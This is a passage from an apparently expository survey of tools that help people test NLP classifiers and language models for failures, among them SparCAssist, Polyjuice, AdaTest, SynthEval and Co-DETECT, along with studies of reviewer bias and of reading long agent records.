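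SparCAssist applies the method to whole words, which the model represents as lists of numbers called embeddings. Let ℓ be the loss for the opposite label, gᵢ its gradient at position i, eᵢ the embedding of the present word and eᵥ that of a replacement v. Then

Δℓ ≈ gᵢ · (eᵥ − eᵢ)

This time the loss should fall, as step 4 requires, so the tool should choose the word with the smallest gᵢ · eᵥ. The formula printed in Zhang and colleagues' paper chooses the largest. Suppose that in "I love this movie" the product is 2.0 for "love", 2.3 for "adore" and −1.5 for "hate". Replacing "love" with "hate" would lower the loss for "negative" by an estimated 3.5, while "adore" would raise it by 0.3. The tool should therefore choose "hate", but the printed formula chooses "adore", which would make the model more confident that the review is positive.

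The likely explanation is that the formula kept HotFlip's maximum while switching to the loss for the other label. With two labels, maximising the loss for the original label and minimising the loss for the opposite label lead to the same word. If p is the probability of the original label, the two gradients are −∇p/p and ∇p/(1 − p), which point in exactly opposite directions. The correct formula is therefore

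v = argmin gᵢ · eᵥ, over all words v in the vocabulary

Zhang and colleagues' rule for choosing positions already fits step 4. It favours words with a high gᵢ · eᵢ, the words whose removal should lower the loss most. The mistake may be only in the printed formula, since software that followed it would rarely flip a prediction.

The gradient gives only a rough estimate because it describes the effect of tiny changes, and replacing a whole word is a much bigger change. Step 5 therefore checks the candidates on the model itself.

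The other option in SparCAssist is a masked language model, which is trained to fill in missing words. The tool hides one word of the rationale and adds a statement that the review has the opposite sentiment. For example, it gives RoBERTa "this movie is ___" and a statement that the review's sentiment is negative, and RoBERTa fills in the blank. The tool repeats this for each word in the rationale, because it has no gradient to rank the positions, and keeps the version with the lowest loss for the opposite label.

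The two options probably find different failures. RoBERTa picks words that fit the sentence, so its edits should read more naturally. But the added statement steers it towards words that make the review negative, such as "hate", and a classifier should change its label in response to those. HotFlip picks words that change the target model's prediction, regardless of meaning. It seems better suited to finding a classifier that reacts to a neutral word such as "film", though it will also produce more nonsense. It also needs the target model's gradients, which an outside reviewer of a proprietary model usually can't get. Zhang and colleagues did not compare how many failures each option finds.

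### What the reviewer sees

After uploading a model and a dataset, the reviewer sees a review on the left of the screen, with the words of the rationale in bold. At first the screen shows only sentences that contain at least one of these words, and a button brings up the full text. When the reviewer selects a sentence, its edited versions appear on the right in the order the tool made them, each with the latest replacement highlighted.

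The order of the edits can reveal a failure that a reviewer would miss by seeing only the final version. If the tool has already changed "love" to "hate" and still has to replace a second word, the prediction did not change when the meaning reversed.

The reviewer rates each counterfactual for plausibility, meaningfulness and *faithfulness*. A sentence is plausible if a person might have written it. Faithfulness, rated from 1 to 5, is how well the prediction matches the reviewer's expectation. The name is unfortunate because researchers usually call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its decision. Zhang and colleagues preferred a scale to a yes-or-no question because the boundary between a positive and a negative review is vague. The faithfulness ratings contribute to a risk score for the model.

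It is important to ask reviewers separately whether a sentence is plausible, since they may find a prediction odd only because the sentence is odd. A low faithfulness rating suggests a failure when the sentence is plausible, but a sentence like "I seventh this movie" is not a valid test.

Reviewers can also override ExPred and choose for themselves which words the tool may replace.

### What the rationale saves and what it hides

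Zhang and colleagues restrict edits to the rationale because a tool that can replace any word would overwhelm annotators with alternatives. A sentence of 20 words offers 21,699 ways to choose one to five words to replace. If ExPred marks four of those words as the rationale, only 15 ways remain. Reviewers have less to read as a result, though their reading shrinks less than the number of choices does, because SparCAssist displays one chain of edits at a time, however many it could have tried. They also see changes to words that plausibly matter.

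Restricting edits to the rationale hides failures that depend on other words. Suppose that many complaints in a company's training data came from Leeds, and that its classifier has learnt to treat the name as a sign of a complaint. Changing "Leeds" to "York" in "The Leeds shop replaced my kettle" might flip the label. A model trained on human markings would probably mark "replaced" but not "Leeds", so the tool would never try this edit. People mark the words that should matter, but shortcuts often involve irrelevant ones, such as the newswire's name in the collection of real and fake news that Verma examined. The markings may also be incomplete, as in the film reviews used to train ExPred, where annotators did not have to mark every passage that supported the label.

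A reviewer who suspects the place name can select it by hand, but this again depends on the reviewer thinking of it. A team could also have the tool edit a random sample of unmarked words, but reviewers would then have more cases to judge. Zhang and colleagues did not test this combination.

SparCAssist also only replaces words, so it can't insert "not" into "I am happy with the repair", which is one of the simplest ways to reverse the meaning. Because it searches for edits that change the prediction, it is poorly suited to finding edits that should change the prediction but don't, though some may turn up during the search.

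### Freer rewrites with Polyjuice

*Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) generates varied rewrites of a sentence without using the target model. It is a version of GPT-2 trained further on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences. A user can enter a sentence alone or also choose one of eight kinds of change, including negation, insertion, deletion and a change of grammatical structure. The user can also mark where the change should go. Naming the kind of change made Polyjuice up to 42% more successful at producing it.

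Only some of these rewrites should change the prediction. Polyjuice can, for instance, turn "It is great for kids" into "It is great for no one". A sentiment classifier that still predicts "positive" has failed, but a search that keeps only edits that change the prediction would discard this case. Wu and colleagues point out that people who write counterfactuals by hand may think of "not great" and overlook "no one". According to *AutoCAD* (2022), handwritten edits can also strengthen existing shortcuts in a dataset or introduce new ones if annotators all make similar changes.

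Zhang and colleagues describe their masked-word option as the method used in Polyjuice, but the two differ in an important way. SparCAssist tells RoBERTa which label to aim for, whereas Polyjuice has no target label. People therefore have to label every Polyjuice rewrite before anyone can tell whether a model has failed on it. Wu and colleagues had crowd workers do this for three tasks, rejecting any rewrite that didn't read naturally. They then kept the rewrites whose correct label differed from that of the original sentence and ran publicly available classifiers on them. These are the results for the best classifier on each task:

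| Task | Accuracy on original sentences | Accuracy on rewrites with a new correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 93.8% | 84.9% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 91.6% | 72.3% |
| Whether two questions are duplicates | 87.5% | 75.3% |

The falls were similar to those on test sets that language researchers wrote by hand. Labelling the rewrites took around 70% less effort than writing counterfactuals manually, which earlier work had found to take four to five minutes each. However, the table covers only failures on rewrites that changed the correct label, because Wu and colleagues removed the rest.

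### How often automatic edits go wrong

Zhang and colleagues report no user study of SparCAssist and no figures on how many of its edits people find plausible. They left for future work the question of how many counterfactuals a reviewer needs to judge. The available evidence comes from related methods.

Changing a few letters usually preserves a text's meaning, because readers can still recognise the words. Ebrahimi and colleagues had crowd workers classify 600 news articles by topic, half of which HotFlip had altered so that a classifier got them wrong. The workers' median accuracy was 87.5% on the untouched articles and 85.7% on the altered ones, so the edits rarely obscured the topic.

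Replacing a whole word is much riskier because it can change the sentence's correct label, as when "good" becomes "bad". Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed a replacement only if the two words had similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and they did not replace common function words. Under these rules, HotFlip could change a sentiment classifier's prediction with one or two replacements in only 41 sentences, or 2% of those the classifier had got right. One was a negative review that called "Enigma" a good name for such an obtuse film. Changing "good" to "terrific" made the classifier get it wrong.

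Zhang and colleagues list no such rules for SparCAssist, so reviewers have to pick out the edits that change the meaning. Looser rules make sense when a person checks every case, because strict rules also exclude useful tests. But they move work from the program to the reviewer, and judging by the 2% figure, flips that clearly preserve the meaning may be rare.

Language models write more natural edits, though not reliably. Crowd workers judged 300 Polyjuice rewrites for each of three tasks and rated 76% to 86% of them as likely to be a native speaker's writing. Wu and colleagues considered this good enough for a tool that people supervise. Still, roughly one rewrite in five sounded wrong, even though a filter had already removed the least fluent. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) reports a more obvious defect, leftover placeholders in some Polyjuice outputs,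 which the researchers deleted before asking people to rate the sentences.

Edits made by newer models still need their labels checked. In *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), five language models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families edited texts to try to change their correct label. Each model used two prompting methods, giving ten combinations of model and method. Ninety native English speakers then labelled samples of 45 edits per combination and task. Depending on the combination, the edits had changed the correct label in 42% to 73% of cases for sentiment and 62% to 87% for news topics.

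An edit that fails to change the correct label can still help a reviewer. If people still consider the text positive but the target model now predicts "negative", the reviewer has found a failure. But if a tool had used the intended label as the right answer, 27% to 58% of the tests built on the sentiment edits would have been invalid.

On a third task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, annotators' labels implied that every sampled edit from all ten combinations had changed the correct label. This is hard to believe for a task with three possible labels, especially as annotators agreed only moderately across the study (Cohen's kappa was 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). Some edits changed the text only partway, so the correct label was unclear.

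Wang and colleagues also tested whether other models could replace the human judges. Of the sentiment edits that Llama 3 70B wrote with one of the two methods, human judges labelled 42% as changing the sentiment, while the same model labelled about 86% that way. (The paper describes its published differences as the judge's rate minus the human rate, but that would put some judges above 100%, so they must be the human rate minus the judge's.) With only 45 edits, the human figure has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which is too small to explain the gap. Models from a different family that had no extra training on the task came closest to the human labels overall, but even the best judges were off by 22.78 percentage points on average. Classifiers trained for each task had the highest accuracy on ordinary test data but were among the poorer judges of edited text.

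Retrying failed edits makes it easier to flip a prediction. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) had a language model rewrite a text, then checked whether the target model's prediction changed. If it didn't, the language model received feedback, such as a written critique, and tried again until the prediction changed or the attempts ran out. With Llama 3.3 70B writing and criticising the edits, the method flipped a BERT classifier's prediction on 90% of news articles, compared with 42% to 64% for three earlier methods. However, the rewrites were sometimes less close to the originals. They scored 0.53 on a measure where 1 means that two texts have the same meaning, while the earlier method that flipped 42% of predictions scored 0.71. A reviewer would therefore have more flips to look at, but in many cases a less precise idea of what caused them.

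*iFlip* counts a rewrite as valid if the target model gives it the intended label, whether or not that label is correct, so a classifier's mistake counts as a success just as a real change of topic does. In its user study, three people rated edits of 10 news articles for how well they explained the model's decision, how clearly they showed how to get a different outcome, and how realistic they were. The raters preferred *iFlip* to two of the earlier methods, but the ratings did not cover whether the classifier's new label was right, which a reviewer needs to know before a model is released.

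## Letting a language model suggest test cases for reviewers to check

SparCAssist and Polyjuice both start from an existing sentence, so their tests stay close to inputs that someone has already collected. A suggesting model can quickly write new inputs from scratch, but many of its tests are invalid because it captures only roughly what the developer expects of the product. People can quickly tell whether a test makes sense, but they write new ones slowly and run out of ideas. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) therefore introduces AdaTest, a tool in which the suggesting model writes the tests and the reviewer decides which ones to keep.

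### How AdaTest works

AdaTest stores tests in nested topics, like folders on a computer, and the reviewer works on one topic at a time. Each test has a *failure score*, which rises as the target model gets closer to failing the test. In Ribeiro and Lundberg's main example, the target model is a commercial Microsoft classifier that labels text as positive, neutral or negative. One topic contains neutral statements about identity, such as "I am an Asian man". The classifier should not label these negative, so the failure score depends on the probability it assigns to that label.

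The reviewer begins with a few tests, all of which the target model may pass. Each round then has five steps:

1. AdaTest picks about seven existing tests and lists them in a prompt. It puts those with high failure scores near the end, where they influence the suggesting model most.
2. The suggesting model, GPT-3 in these experiments, continues the list with a new test. AdaTest repeats the request, typically for 25 to 150 suggestions.
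3. AdaTest runs the target model on all the suggestions and sorts them by failure score.
4. The reviewer reads the top few, rejects the invalid ones, and files the rest under the topic or a new subtopic.
5. The tests that the reviewer kept become candidates for the next prompt.

In the identity example, the first round produced "I am a racial minority", which the classifier wrongly labelled negative. It also produced "I am tired of being silenced", but the reviewer rejected this test because negative was the correct label. Some statements about immigration came close to failing. The reviewer gave them their own subtopic and asked for more, and the next suggestions included clear failures.

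AdaTest varies the tests it puts in each prompt, because the suggestions would soon resemble one another if every prompt contained the seven worst failures. It adds random noise to the scores, skips some tests at random, and favours tests that differ from those already in the prompt. It also requests one new test at a time, because the items in a long generated list tend to converge on one subject.

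Ribeiro and Lundberg describe a participant in their study who gradually reached a failure by adding four suggestions in turn. The classifier assigned "This is not good" a probability of 0 for the label "positive". That probability rose to 0.28 for a sentence that began "I didn't think" and criticised a pizza, to 0.60 for a similar complaint about Thai escargot, and to 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

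All four sentences are negative. The classifier did not label the second one positive, because its probability of being positive was below a third, and the highest of three probabilities that add up to 1 must be at least a third. The test was still useful because it led the search towards sentences with "I didn't think", and the classifier failed on the next two. Few people would think to try the sentence about the eggs after seeing the classifier handle "This is not good" easily.

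Sorting by failure score also pushes invalid tests towards the top. If a test has the wrong expectation, the target model "fails" it by giving the right answer. Suppose that a suggesting model writes 200 tests for a classifier with two labels, and that 20 of them have the wrong expectation. The number of apparent failures then depends on how good the classifier is:

| Share of inputs the classifier gets right | Real failures | Invalid tests it "fails" | Invalid share of apparent failures |
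|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 36 of 180 | 16 of 20 | 31% |
| 95% | 9 of 180 | 19 of 20 | 68% |

With the better classifier, more than two-thirds of the tests at the top of the reviewer's list are invalid. A suggesting model that was accurate enough for testing the classifiers of 2022 may therefore waste a lot of a reviewer's time when the target model is stronger. Reviewers are less likely to notice a wrong expectation when the target model makes the same mistake, because the test then passes and moves to the bottom of the list.

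### Experiments with experts and non-experts

Ribeiro and Lundberg first compared AdaTest with CheckList. Ten people with a background in machine learning and language processing tested Microsoft's classifier and GPT-2, which suggested the next word in a sentence. Each person completed eight tasks, using one of the two tools to test one model on one topic. For each task, they received four tests that the model passed and had eight minutes to find as many failures on the topic as possible. The researchers randomised the order of the tools and built an interface for CheckList that matched AdaTest's.

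Participants found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as without it, not counting invalid tests and near-duplicates. The gain appeared on both models and every topic. A participant found fewer failures with AdaTest in only one case, and the difference was a single test.

This result mainly compares AdaTest with CheckList's templates, not with CheckList as a whole. Most of CheckList's benefit in 2020 came from its list of capabilities, which could help little here because the researchers had already chosen the topics. Like Yang and colleagues, they also counted failing sentences rather than separate faults, which favours a tool built to find more sentences like the last one that failed. The experiment therefore shows that AdaTest helps people find failures within a topic they have been given, but not that it helps them choose the right topics.

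The second experiment involved 24 people in the United States with no background in programming, data science or machine learning. Half described themselves as progressive and half as conservative. They tested the Perspective API, a model that detects toxic comments, by looking for acceptable political statements that it labelled toxic. Each person covered both left-wing and right-wing opinions, and could write only statements they would consider appropriate to post. For the side they disagreed with, they had to imagine what a supporter would post.

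On each topic, participants spent five minutes with an interface that updated the model's prediction at every keystroke, then ten minutes with AdaTest. The interface was an improved version of Dynabench, a platform on which crowd workers write inputs to fool a model. Participants found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. In its account of the research, Microsoft describes the gain more cautiously as "up to" tenfold.

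AdaTest always came second, so participants had already spent five minutes learning where the model went wrong. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimated that this learning could account for at most a 2.5-fold gain, the improvement participants made with the simpler interface between their first and second topics. Dividing the tenfold gain by 2.5 leaves a fourfold gain. That is probably conservative, because participants had practised for 15 minutes before returning to the simpler interface but only five before first using AdaTest. However, the estimate doesn't account for AdaTest sessions lasting ten minutes rather than five, which gave a search that builds on its earlier finds more time to produce results.

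Six other people then checked whether they could imagine posting the statements meant to express their own political views. They accepted statements half as often when the participant writing them did not share those views. A model can suggest dozens of political statements in seconds, but the reviewer still has to know which ones a real supporter would consider reasonable. A team that counts every failure found by outsiders will therefore include many tests that the people concerned would reject. Ribeiro and Lundberg concluded that it may be important to recruit testers from each group a model could affect, and that a tool non-experts can use makes this more practical.

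They also asked a bilingual speaker with no technical background to look for English-to-Portuguese translations that got people's gender wrong. The speaker found 32 with AdaTest and 4 with an interface like the one in the second experiment. The AdaTest sentences that exposed these errors were also more varied. They covered 30 subjects and 27 predicates, while everything the speaker wrote by hand covered 15 and 11, all about relatives and jobs. One person's results are weak evidence, but they suggest that AdaTest finds more than variations on a single mistake.

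### Giving the reviewer more control

Reviewers using AdaTest could choose which tests to keep, but they couldn't tell the suggesting model in words what they wanted, or see what it treated as similar. Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, extended the tool to address this. Their version, AdaTest++, has several new features:

- Reviewers can type a request in ordinary language, such as "Write sentences about friendship."
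- The topic tree is always visible and shows how many tests in each topic passed and failed.
- Reviewers can mark a result "Not sure" as well as pass or fail. The tool puts these tests in a separate folder so that reviewers can consider them together later.
- Reviewers can choose from five prompt templates and fill in the details.

To write the templates, Rastogi and colleagues watched six researchers test a sentiment classifier while thinking aloud. Each researcher had studied the social effects of algorithms for more than seven years. They drew on what they already knew, such as that models often struggle with negation, and formed theories from the failures they saw. One noticed that the classifier labelled "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, and suspected that it would misjudge any sentence with a happy first half and an unhappy second half.

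One of the templates lets reviewers test a theory like this by writing part of a sentence and having the model that suggests tests fill the gap, as in "The employee gives their best effort but ___". With two others, reviewers can request tests in a given style on a given subject, or tests that use a particular phrase. With the remaining two, they can request more tests like the ones selected, or a list of the kinds of test a subject might need, which serves much the same purpose as Weaver's map.

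Six practitioners from a large technology company then tried the finished tool for 30 minutes each. Three looked for identity-based bias in Microsoft's sentiment classifier, starting with 13 topics the researchers supplied. The other three looked for false answers from a question-answering bot built on GPT-3, the same model that suggested the test cases.

| Average per person | Sentiment classifier | Question-answering bot |
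|---|---|---|
| Failures saved | 27.6 | 19.6 |
| Passes saved | 24.0 | 21.3 |
| Tests marked "Not sure" | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| Share of failures from the suggesting model | 80% | 64% |

Rastogi and colleagues report a rate of 0.83 failures a minute, although the averages in the table come to about 0.79. They compared their result with earlier studies, in which people found 0.2 to 0.5 failures a minute with CheckList and 0.6 to 2 with AdaTest. Participants in those studies had an easier task because they were given a specific topic and some starting tests. Because the tasks differed and there was no control group, the comparison can't show whether the new features helped. The rate may be near the bottom of AdaTest's range because the task was harder or because the new features made little difference.

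The "Not sure" button was most useful for free text. Participants used it for about 13% of the tests they saved for the bot, compared with 3% for the classifier. One participant was unsure how to mark an answer that named the Alps as the most popular place for a skiing holiday. Often in such cases, nobody has decided what the product should do, and developers can settle that before release. If reviewers had only been able to choose pass or fail, they would have had to guess, and their guesses would have affected the failure count.

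Rastogi and colleagues state that their study did not ask participants to assess the potential impact of the model as a whole. They therefore analysed how people came across surprising behaviour, organised their tests and formed theories, but not how they reached an overall assessment. This leaves out the judgment that matters most before a release, which is whether the model is fit for use. A reviewer may find and organise many failures and still have little idea whether it is.

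### Showing only the cases where two models disagree

AdaTest can calculate a failure score only for tests with a stated expectation. SynthEval (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) avoids this requirement by comparing the target model with a second, reference model. It shows people the inputs on which the two models disagree most.

In their experiments, LLaMA2 7B, a language model released in 2023, both wrote the inputs and served as the reference model. It produced 100,000 sentences for each task, building each one from a few words taken from an existing dataset. The target model and the reference model then classified all of them. SynthEval scores each sentence x by the size of the disagreement:

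d(x) = | p_T(ŷ | x) − p_R(ŷ | x) |

Here ŷ is the target model's most probable label, and p_T and p_R are the probabilities that the target and reference models give it. SynthEval sorts the sentences by this score. People then look for recurring phrases in the top 10,000, guess what causes the mistakes, and write templates to check their guess on sentences whose correct label they know.

Zhao and colleagues found twelve such patterns for sentiment and eight for toxicity. Their strongest sentiment classifier, a version of RoBERTa trained on 15 datasets, scored 92.4% on a standard set of film-review sentences but only 10.17% on sentences like "I thought this book was awful. I was wrong." The low score is for a single pattern, and the study doesn't measure how often people write that way.

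This approach can't reveal errors that both models share. Suppose the complaint classifier receives the message "Great, another broken kettle" and gives "not a complaint" a probability of 0.95. If the reference model recognises the sarcasm and gives that label 0.10, the disagreement is 0.85 and the message goes near the top of the list. If the reference model also misses the sarcasm and gives the label 0.90, the disagreement is only 0.05 and the message goes near the bottom, where nobody will read it.

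Accuracy figures do not show how many errors SynthEval hides in this way. On the film reviews, the RoBERTa classifier got 76 sentences in every 1,000 wrong and the reference model got 70 wrong. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about five sentences, and SynthEval would hide about 7% of the classifier's errors. If the errors overlapped as much as possible, both would be wrong on 70, and it would hide 92%. Zhao and colleagues did not measure the overlap.

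Different models can share errors. Zhao and colleagues tested a second, smaller classifier, and both classifiers misclassified every sentence like "This book is a perfect little atrocity." Nobody would have found this pattern if either had served as the other's reference model. Using several reference models would help, because an error would stay hidden only if all of them made it. Reviewers could also read a random sample of the sentences on which the models agree.

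Reviewers also can't tell from a disagreement alone which model is wrong. The reference model scored 93.0% on the film reviews, barely more than the classifier being tested, so people still have to judge the sentences. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overlooked some patterns. They also noticed failures on irony and similes but couldn't turn them into templates. Their experiments measured the classifiers' accuracy, not the reviewers' performance, so it is unclear how much time the sorting saves.

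### Working out the policy while testing it

All these tools work best when the reviewer knows what the model should do. With a subject like hate speech, people often find out what they mean by a rule only when they see a case it doesn't cover. Two interfaces from 2025 help them refine the rules while they work.

*Co-DETECT* (2025) describes a tool for researchers who sort texts into categories. The user supplies draft rules for sorting and 500 to 1,000 texts. GPT-4.1 labels each text and indicates its confidence. When confidence is low, it also writes an explanation of what makes the text difficult and a proposed rule for handling it. The tool groups similar explanations into clusters of 10 to 20, and DeepSeek-R1, another language model, writes a general description and a rule for each cluster. The user then decides which rules to add and has GPT-4.1 label all the texts again.

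Reading a few cluster descriptions is much quicker than reading hundreds of uncertain cases, provided the descriptions are accurate. Three participants checked 41 texts and judged that the descriptions fitted 33 of them. Of the ten users in the wider study, nine thought the tool might help them discover new edge cases, but four worried that it might overlook some. Five of the ten were co-authors of the paper, so the favourable ratings may be biased.

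The 40% had good reason to worry, because the tool relies on the confidence GPT-4.1 reports. If GPT-4.1 misreads a kind of text but reports high confidence, the tool won't flag it. SynthEval at least uses a second model, which might give a different answer.

The revised rules improved GPT-4.1's labels on three test datasets. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.21 to 0.25 for hate speech, from 0.28 to 0.30 for negative emotions, and from 0.03 to 0.33 for positive emotions. The last gain was so large mainly because the original rules led GPT-4.1 to miss almost all positive emotions that they didn't explicitly mention. The study evaluated labelling rules and did not involve reviewing a model for release, but a team could use the same method to find gaps in its expectations before it starts counting failures.

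*Data-Model Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2025) deals more directly with products. Many developers now control a language model by writing instructions for it rather than training it. Lee and Kahng interviewed five practitioners and found that they often tested these instructions informally. One team had three developers try roughly 100 queries over an hour or two, and approved the instructions if the results looked good.

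Lee and Kahng's tool saves each failure as a permanent test. It generates difficult inputs, runs the target model on them, and has the user mark each answer as good or bad. For a bad answer, the user explains what is wrong, with suggestions from the tool if needed. The tool then writes three similar inputs to check whether the explanation applies more widely, proposes a change to the instructions, and reruns every stored test. A language model gives the new answers a provisional rating, which the user can correct.

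In their example, a bank's chatbot refuses to explain how to manage a credit score because the customer also mentioned applying for jobs. The user might decide that the bot should answer questions about credit scores whatever else the customer mentions. The three new inputs could combine credit scores with renting a flat or getting married, to test whether the bot refuses those too.

Twelve university students in South Korea used this tool and a simpler version to write instructions for moderating online comments. They had up to ten minutes with each. The simpler version let them edit the instructions and add their own tests, but didn't generate tests or suggest revisions. With the full tool, they built test sets of 13.4 cases on average, compared with 7.2 with the simpler version. This difference is to be expected, because the tool writes the extra cases itself. Their instructions were also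 longer with the full tool, at 112 words compared with 82, and eight of the twelve included concrete examples, compared with one with the simpler version.

Lee and Kahng also checked whether the moderation matched what participants wanted. After each session, participants labelled 20 comments that the researchers had set aside, and the researchers compared these labels with the model's decisions. The average F1 score was 0.68 with the full tool and 0.58 without it. If the tool had no effect, a difference this large would still occur about 9% of the time, so the evidence is weak. Because participants labelled the comments after using the tool, the higher score may also partly reflect participants adopting the tool's suggestions as their own policy.

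A growing test set can show whether revised instructions have broken something that used to work. It is less useful for measuring quality, because the user keeps revising the instructions until the model passes those tests. Some participants also found the generated cases too similar and struggled to rate borderline answers as simply good or bad. One feared that users would stop thinking for themselves and leave the ratings to the automated judge.

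### Does showing likely failures first mislead the reviewer?

Sorting tests by how likely they are to fail makes reviewers much faster, but reviewers then mostly see the target model at its worst and may misjudge how it usually behaves.

Sorting is most useful when failures are rare. Suppose the target model fails 4 of 100 suggested tests and the reviewer has time to read 20. If the tests are in random order, the reviewer has about a 40% chance of seeing no failures, but sorting puts all four at the top. A sorted list can also give stronger reassurance. If the tests are valid and the score tracks failure closely, a pass at the top of the list means that the other 99 pass too, whereas 20 passes in random order leave the remaining 80 uncertain.

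But the reviewer in this example sees four failures in 20 tests, or 20%, when the model failed only 4% of the suggestions. The tool could easily correct this error by showing the number of failures in all 100 tests, which it has already run. AdaTest++ shows pass and fail counts, but only for the tests that reviewers saved. Two of the six practitioners did not save arithmetic questions that the bot answered correctly, so their counts made the bot look worse at arithmetic than it was.

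Rastogi and colleagues regarded this as confirmation bias, and they also saw it in participants' requests. One participant requested sentences that showed bias against Mormons, to see whether the classifier mislabelled them, but never asked for unbiased sentences about Mormons. Those would have helped show whether the classifier was reacting to the group or to the hostile wording. Changing the order of the results would not have removed the confirmation bias in this case, because it came from the participant's own request.

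Selective testing also distorts comparisons between models. AdaTest can show results for two models while searching for failures in only one. When Ribeiro and Lundberg targeted Microsoft's classifier, the suggestions tended to expose more failures in it than in Google's. A reviewer could easily conclude that Google's was better, although the tool had not searched for its weak points. In another trial, Google's classifier passed all the immigration tests developed for Microsoft's, but one round of new suggestions revealed a pattern of failures in it.

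Experiments also suggest that correcting a system makes people think less of it. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) tested this with a simulated system that detected objects in images. Participants who gave it feedback trusted it less and considered it less accurate, even if its accuracy had improved in response. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Ragan, 2026) reports the same effect from three further experiments, for tasks with an objectively correct answer. These studies varied whether people gave feedback, not the order in which they saw cases, but they suggest that a reviewer's general impression is a poor measure of accuracy, especially after a long session of marking failures.

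The surrounding cases can also affect how people judge a single case, perhaps in the opposite direction. Roegiest and Cormack (2016), in *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification*, had people judge whether documents were relevant to a topic. Participants judged the same documents relevant about 54% of the time when the rest of the set came from random or uncertain cases, but only 42% of the time when the rest had been selected as likely to be relevant. If people judge failures the same way, a reviewer who has just read ten outrageous answers may let a mildly wrong one pass. The reviewer could then record too few failures and still think the model is worse than it is.

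In a direct test, two groups of reviewers would examine the same model, one with sorted cases and one with random cases, and then predict how often it would fail on new inputs. The AdaTest, AdaTest++ and SynthEval studies did not collect such predictions. Until someone runs that experiment, a team can use the sorted list to find faults and have reviewers judge a separate random sample, ideally of real messages, before asking them how reliable the model is.

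## Helping reviewers read long answers and agent records

Most of the tools described so far show reviewers short inputs and outputs, which a person can judge in seconds. When the target model writes a page of instructions or takes dozens of actions, the reviewer has to find the failure before judging it. Fluent writing makes failures harder to find, because every sentence can sound right even when a step is missing or contradicts another.

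### Failures behind well-written text

Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *How2Everything*, had language models write step-by-step instructions for everyday goals, such as selling a share in a jointly owned apartment. Annotators saw the goal, a reference procedure from a web page and the model's version, and looked for *critical failures*, meaning omissions, contradictions or other faults serious enough to stop someone from reaching the goal. The reference procedure for selling the apartment share includes a 30-day wait while the co-owners decide whether to buy it. The model's five steps cover the notary, the letter and the transfer in a sensible order but omit the wait.

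In the pilot, which produced 300 annotations, many annotators either mistakenly treated every departure from the reference as critical or overlooked indisputable failures because the text read coherently. One procedure with such a failure told the reader to cut a board into five equal pieces, and later to stack them with the largest on top and the smallest at the bottom. Agreement between annotators was only 0.273 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

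Chang and colleagues then rewrote the training to take annotators through five examples of critical failures and six of acceptable differences. Annotators had to click through every step and could not submit an answer for the first 90 seconds. After a short qualification test, the researchers chose the three people who had understood the task best and had them label 200 procedures. Agreement on whether a procedure contained any critical failure was 0.593, but agreement on where the first failure occurred was only 0.307.

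The researchers changed several things at once, so we can't tell which helped. Choosing the people who best grasped the definition would raise agreement even if the new training did nothing. High agreement doesn't guarantee correct verdicts, since three people can all overlook the same missing step. Chang and colleagues also excluded procedures that require specialist knowledge, which reviewers of a medical or legal product could not exclude.

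Careful reading was expensive even for these short texts. The 600 judgments cost $3,600 at an average of $28 an hour, or up to 13 minutes each. The reference procedures in the full benchmark average fewer than 100 tokens (about 75 English words).

### The length of an agent's record

The record of an agent's work can be several hundred times longer. For *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,243 records of search agents that had given a wrong answer. A search agent is a language model that answers difficult questions by searching the web and reading pages. The median record had 43 messages and 39,400 tokens, but some very long records raised the average to 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens. About three-quarters of the text came from the search tool and the web pages, and most of the rest was the agent's own reasoning.

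A person reading 250 words a minute would need more than three hours to read the average record. Reading all 1,243 would take about 4,000 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work. In a larger review, Anthropic's staff reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs, which would take 23,500 hours to read even at ten minutes each.

A final answer can look convincing even when the agent's record contradicts it, so a reviewer who reads only the last message can miss the error. One question in the collection asked for the smallest cube number that is the sum of two different positive cubes in two different ways. No such number exists, because Fermat's Last Theorem rules out any cube that is the sum of two positive cubes. Near the start of its record, the agent noted that the answer had to be a cube, which ruled out 1729. It still answered 1729, a famous number, and supported it with the correct sums 1³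 + 12³ and 9³ + 10³.

In a quarter of the failed runs, the correct answer appeared word for word in text the agent had retrieved, but the agent gave a different one. A reviewer therefore also couldn't tell whether a run had succeeded by searching its record for the correct answer. Agents rarely stopped after going wrong. They made an average of 16.7 more tool calls after the step that Liang and colleagues identified as the critical error, which leaves the reviewer a lot of orderly-looking work to read.

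### Having a model mark suspect passages

Tools that help with reading could save reviewers enough time to get through records they would otherwise skip. They could also make reviewers' verdicts more accurate. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a tool that halves reading time might leave verdicts no better, or make them worse.

In *pre-screening*, a model marks suspect passages and a person confirms or rejects them. Liang and colleagues used it to label their collection because they thought reading every record in full would take too long. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the question, the agent's answer, the correct answer and the whole record. The model proposed a few passages where the error might lie, with a short reason and an error type for each. An annotator then checked the proposals against the record and could move the error to an earlier step, change its type or discard the proposal.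 All four annotators belonged to the research team and had at least a year's experience in agent research.

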